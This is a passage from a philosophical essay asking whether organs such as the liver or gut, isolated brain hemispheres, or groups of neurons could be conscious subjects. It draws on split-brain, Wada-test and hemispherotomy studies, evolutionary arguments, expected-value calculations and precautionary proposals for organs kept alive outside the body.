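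Levin accepts that a body contains many minds. He compares it to an ecosystem, with huge numbers of simple minds, some at a middle level and perhaps one on a human scale. He also doubts that the human mind is put together from the smaller ones, so he doesn't have to explain how billions of dim experiences could add up to a vivid one. His position is coherent, and if Blackmon and Schwitzgebel are right, no good rule excludes it. But it describes what a body might contain, and his numbers are only an example.

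### Whether it makes sense to say that a liver feels

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that words such as "see", "think" and "feel pain" apply only to human beings and to animals that behave somewhat like them. A person needs a brain to think, but the person does the thinking, just as an aeroplane needs engines to fly, but the aeroplane does the flying. They call applying such words to a part of an animal the mereological fallacy. In their view, "the brain decides" is senseless rather than false, and "the liver feels" would be too, so they would reject both claims without considering any evidence.

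Descriptions of a whole often don't transfer to its parts. For example, it would be a mistake to infer from a patient's pain that the liver is in pain. Levin instead starts from what the liver itself does and contains, so even if his evidence is weak, he hasn't committed this fallacy.

Dennett replied in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007) that philosophers can't discover what it makes sense to say by consulting their own habits of speech. Scientists began to describe parts of brains as comparing, guessing and remembering because the descriptions helped them find out how brains work. Dennett thinks such parts have reduced versions of belief and desire, which still simpler parts help to explain. But he agrees that it would be a mistake to credit them with beliefs or pains in the full sense. His reply therefore supports talk of cognition in organs but not the claim that organs suffer.

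Carrie Figdor goes further in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). She argues that biologists mean the words literally when they write that neurons anticipate or that flies decide, and that mathematical models now show what the words refer to. In one model of decision-making, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds. The model fits data from people judging which way a cloud of dots is moving and from fruit flies choosing between two strengths of an odour. If the model describes what deciding is, then both the people and the flies decide. Even if this argument is correct, it applies only to abilities for which there is such a model, and researchers have no comparable model of feeling pain that they could fit to data from a liver.

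The linguistic objection also seems to rule out questions that make sense. If it were right, it would be senseless to ask whether a living brain in a laboratory is suffering, since a brain doesn't behave like an animal. Yet people understand that question, and some ethicists think it is urgent.

### Split brains and the unity of consciousness

Someone who hears rain while feeling cold usually has one experience that includes both, which philosophers call phenomenal unity. The contents also have access unity if the person can report them and use them together in deciding what to do. Blackmon points out that the unity of a person's consciousness doesn't rule out another subject in their head, although some people infer that it does. If a brain contained several subjects, each could find its own experience unified and conclude that it was the only one.

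The usual test case is patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the brain's hemispheres. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others flashed words or pictures to one side of these patients' visual field. A picture of a key on the left reached only the right hemisphere. Because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, patients often said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out a key by touch from a set of hidden objects.

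The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter concludes that there are two subjects in each split-brain patient. As Joe Gottlieb summarises her argument in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, each hemisphere can support experience, and nobody can report or use both hemispheres' contents together, so the two sets of experiences belong to different points of view. The doubtful step is the inference that if contents can't be reported or used together (a lack of access unity), they aren't experienced together (a lack of phenomenal unity). The philosopher Tim Bayne rejects this inference. When people glimpse a grid of letters, they say they saw all of them, although they can name only a few, so perhaps experiences can be unified even if nobody can use them together.

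The evidence is also more mixed than the classic experiments suggest. Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients mostly act as one person. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could say where a shape had appeared anywhere in their visual field and point to it with either hand, but couldn't compare shapes on opposite sides. Gottlieb gives at most a 10% chance that split-brain patients contain more than one subject.

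Even if Schechter is right, that adds little support to the claim that organs have minds. Each hemisphere has the kind of cortex that supports a talking person, and the right one can answer questions using a hand. A liver has never supported a subject who could report anything. Since experts disagree about whether even a hemisphere that can pick out a key is a separate subject, the evidence for a mind in an organ that can't respond to any question must be much weaker.

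Octopus arms are a closer comparison, because they contain about two-thirds of the animal's neurons, and a severed arm still grasps objects and pulls away from a pin. Some philosophers have wondered whether an octopus contains nine subjects, one for the central brain and one for each arm. Gottlieb puts the probability that it normally contains nine at no more than 2.5%. There is good evidence that octopuses feel pain. After an injection of acid they groom the spot, stop when they receive a local anaesthetic, and later prefer the place where they got relief. But according to Gottlieb, the central brain processes the harmful signals, so the octopus may feel pain in its arm without the arm itself feeling it. The gut, like an octopus arm, has many neurons and considerable independence, but there is no evidence that either has a preference for relief.

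### Losing one hemisphere for a few minutes

In the Wada test, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time before some brain operations to find out which side controls language. Blackmon quotes a patient who recognised an object while the left side was anaesthetised but had no words for anything, as if every name were on the tip of the tongue. Patients can remember what it was like to lose one side, get it back, and then lose the other.

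Blackmon thinks this supports overlapping subjects, because if the right hemisphere notices that it has lost its words, it must have been conscious before, when it was part of a larger conscious brain. Otherwise, its memory of having had words is either false or a memory of someone else's experience. Defenders of exclusion reply that consciousness shrinks into the working hemisphere and expands again afterwards.

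The shrinking account seems at least as good. A pianist who injures her left hand and keeps playing with her right can remember playing with both, and nobody infers that the right hand was a second pianist all along. Similarly, one person could have an experience that depends on the whole brain at noon and on half of it five minutes later. Blackmon's dilemma arises only if the subject is a brain region rather than the person. Still, the case shows that a part's ability to describe the loss of the rest might be evidence of a hidden subject, though an organ outside the body has never given anything like that description.

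### One hemisphere cut off from everything

In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, from the other hemisphere and from the deeper structures of the brain, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient remains conscious with the other hemisphere. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports IQ scores from 47 to 102 after such operations. The highest score was from a young woman whose right hemisphere was disconnected when she was ten.

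The disconnected hemisphere can't move or report anything, and it receives almost no information from outside, except sometimes smell. It is therefore the nearest real case to an isolated subsystem. It is also a much better candidate for being a separate subject than any other organ, because it is human cortex that was once part of a conscious child's brain.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten children while they were awake, before surgery and between seven months and three years afterwards. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back of one in the other three. The researchers measured how steeply the strength of the signal falls as its frequency rises. Roughly,

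P(f) = c · f^β,

where P is power at frequency f, c is a constant, and β is negative. If β is −1, the signal has a tenth as much power at 10 cycles per second as at 1, and if β is −2, it has a hundredth. The fall is usually steeper in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics than in wakefulness.

After surgery, β became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Its average there fell between the averages for 44 healthy children in the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements), while activity on the connected side resembled wakefulness. Large slow waves also appeared on the disconnected side. Colombo and colleagues tentatively conclude that awareness there is absent or reduced. They attribute the change mainly to the loss of signals from below the cortex, because the other hemisphere had also lost its connections across the brain but still showed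 wakeful activity.

Brain scans are more ambiguous. Bauer and colleagues looked at the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. They found its typical pattern in the eight isolated hemispheres that had enough undamaged tissue to analyse. They regard this network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and Colombo and colleagues add that it can persist in coma and under anaesthesia. The isolated hemispheres also lacked some of the usual opposition between activity in this network and activity in other regions, which might indicate a lower level of consciousness. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, an earlier study of two children, found that activity in the disconnected side resembled that of minimally conscious patients.

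The recordings don't rule out experience in the isolated cortex. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, are conscious despite strong slow waves. But the recordings considerably weaken the isolation premise. Half a human brain probably loses most or all of its awareness when its deeper connections are cut, so it is risky to assume that 10,000 neurons would be conscious alone.

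The result applies less directly to organs such as the liver. A liver doesn't depend on the brainstem to keep it awake, so isolation needn't have the same effect on it. Researchers also can't repeat the test on a liver, because they can interpret β only by relying on many people's reports, after waking up, of whether they experienced anything. Nobody knows whether a liver can be awake or, if it can, what that would look like.

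### Parts that evolved to serve a whole

Functionalists think that anything with the right organisation has a mind. Fischer and colleagues argue that this doesn't commit functionalists to hidden subjects. A human brain has about 430,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but functionalism doesn't imply that it contains 430,000 minds like a fly's, because having enough neurons doesn't guarantee the causal relations that make something a state of pain.

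Evolution gives a reason to expect that groups of neurons in a human brain lack the functions needed for feeling. A fly's brain has to find food, avoid danger and choose mates for a whole fly. Selection favoured groups of neurons in a human brain for contributing to human behaviour, for example by sharpening vision or distinguishing more kinds of object. It would be a remarkable coincidence for a group that evolved to detect edges to also have the organisation of a complete fly. Fischer and colleagues suspect that some functions needed for feeling, such as selective attention, bring information together at a high level, so a brain is unlikely to perform them thousands of times at once.

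The argument applies even more clearly to the liver, which evolved to process blood for an animal and has never had to decide where to go or what to risk. Levin could object that a part can serve a whole and still have a mind. Worker honeybees rarely reproduce, and selection shaped them largely through their contribution to the colony, yet they may well be conscious. This is a good objection to the claim that parts can't be subjects. But a worker bee serves the colony by flying to distant flowers, remembering them and coming home, which takes much the same abilities as a solitary bee needs. A liver doesn't need those abilities to serve the body. Fischer and colleagues therefore ask for positive evidence that a part has the relevant organisation, and say they know of none for groups of neurons in the brain.

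### Counting hidden subjects

Low probabilities can still have large consequences if there are enough possible subjects. To illustrate this, Fischer and colleagues suppose that someone gives a credence of 0.2 to each of three claims: the isolation premise, the embedding premise and, if both are true, the claim that groups of 10,000 neurons are conscious. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 8.6 million such groups. The probability that all three claims are true is

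0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

If they aren't all true, assume that the brain has only the one familiar subject. The expected number of subjects is then

0.008 × 8,600,000 + 0.992 × 1 ≈ 68,801.

By the same method, a chicken, with about 220 million neurons, has an expected 177 subjects. With credences of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the expected number for a human is still about 1,076. In the first calculation, the brain has a 99.2% chance of containing exactly one subject, and the average comes almost entirely from a 0.8% chance that it contains millions.

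The same method gives large numbers for organs at almost any credence. If a liver has 200 billion cells, it can be divided into 20 million groups of 10,000. Someone who thought there was one chance in a million that all such groups were conscious would still expect 20 subjects in every liver. The result depends mostly on how many cells a liver has and how someone chooses to divide them.

Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on such figures. They asked whether hidden subjects would favour spending money on people rather than chickens. If human and chicken welfare count equally, the estimates they cite make campaigns for hens thousands of times more cost-effective than the best health charities. The expected number of hidden subjects differs between people and chickens by a factor of only about 390, which is too little to reverse that ranking. A theory on which small groups of neurons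 are conscious would also probably imply that mites and ants are conscious. There may be two million mites on a human body and 20 quadrillion ants in the world, so anyone who accepted the theory would have reason to turn their attention to them.

We also don't know what would be good for a hidden subject. It might have no pleasant or unpleasant experiences, or it might enjoy what the person hates. If thousands of subjects felt every physical pain but only one felt grief, a stubbed toe might matter more than a bereavement. Someone could also invent an opposite theory on which small brains suffer more because they have fewer ways of coping. There is so little evidence to decide between such theories that a new argument could suddenly reverse the priorities. Fischer and colleagues recommend looking for ways to test the hypothesis and, until then, strictly limiting spending based on it.

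The arithmetic also assumes that the groups don't overlap. If they do, two subjects might share a single pain, and it isn't obvious whether to count it once or twice. Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo discuss this problem in *Overlapping Minds and the Hedonic Calculus* (2024). If a device linked the brains of two otherwise separate people so that they shared one headache, counting it twice seems right, because it would spoil both their days. If two subjects shared nearly everything, as a brain and the same brain without one neuron would, counting it once seems right. Roelofs and Sebo suggest that a feeling's value depends on the rest of the experience it belongs to, so the more two subjects' other experiences differ, the closer a shared pain comes to counting twice.

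This would avoid a strange result that Cutter discusses. Larger people contain far more overlapping parts than smaller people, so if every part counted fully, a doctor with one dose of painkiller should give it to the larger of two patients in equal pain. A liver's pain would still count fully and separately, because a liver that felt anything would share almost none of its experience with the person.

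### Precaution for organs outside the body

The closest existing proposal concerns brains. Researchers restored circulation and some cell functions in pig brains four hours after slaughter and maintained them for six hours. They had anaesthetics ready in case the coordinated activity associated with consciousness appeared, but saw none. In *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, Brandon Long and David Resnik, who also wrote *Mind Everywhere* with Levin, recommend stronger precautions. Researchers could give anaesthetics from the start, cut part of the cingulate cortex to prevent suffering from pain, and perhaps add opioids against boredom or loneliness. The main reason for such caution is that these brains once supported consciousness and still have the structures that did so.

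An isolated liver has no such history, and the precautions don't transfer to it. It has no cingulate cortex, and nobody knows what dose of anaesthetic, if any, would remove a liver's experience. It also isn't a sentience candidate in Birch's sense, because nobody has evidence that would help identify what might make it suffer. Delaying a transplant to protect the liver would endanger a patient who can certainly suffer, and might not help the liver.

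Isolated intestine deserves a little more thought because it has neurons, reflexes and some ability to change with experience. Opioids would be a poor precaution because they slow the gut directly, so researchers couldn't tell whether they had relieved any suffering. It would be better to first test whether a piece of intestine gives up nutrients to avoid overstretching, and whether this response changes with the amount of nutrients or stretching involved. If it did, researchers would have a reason to avoid overstretching it, or to block its nerves with a local anaesthetic before experiments that require overstretching.
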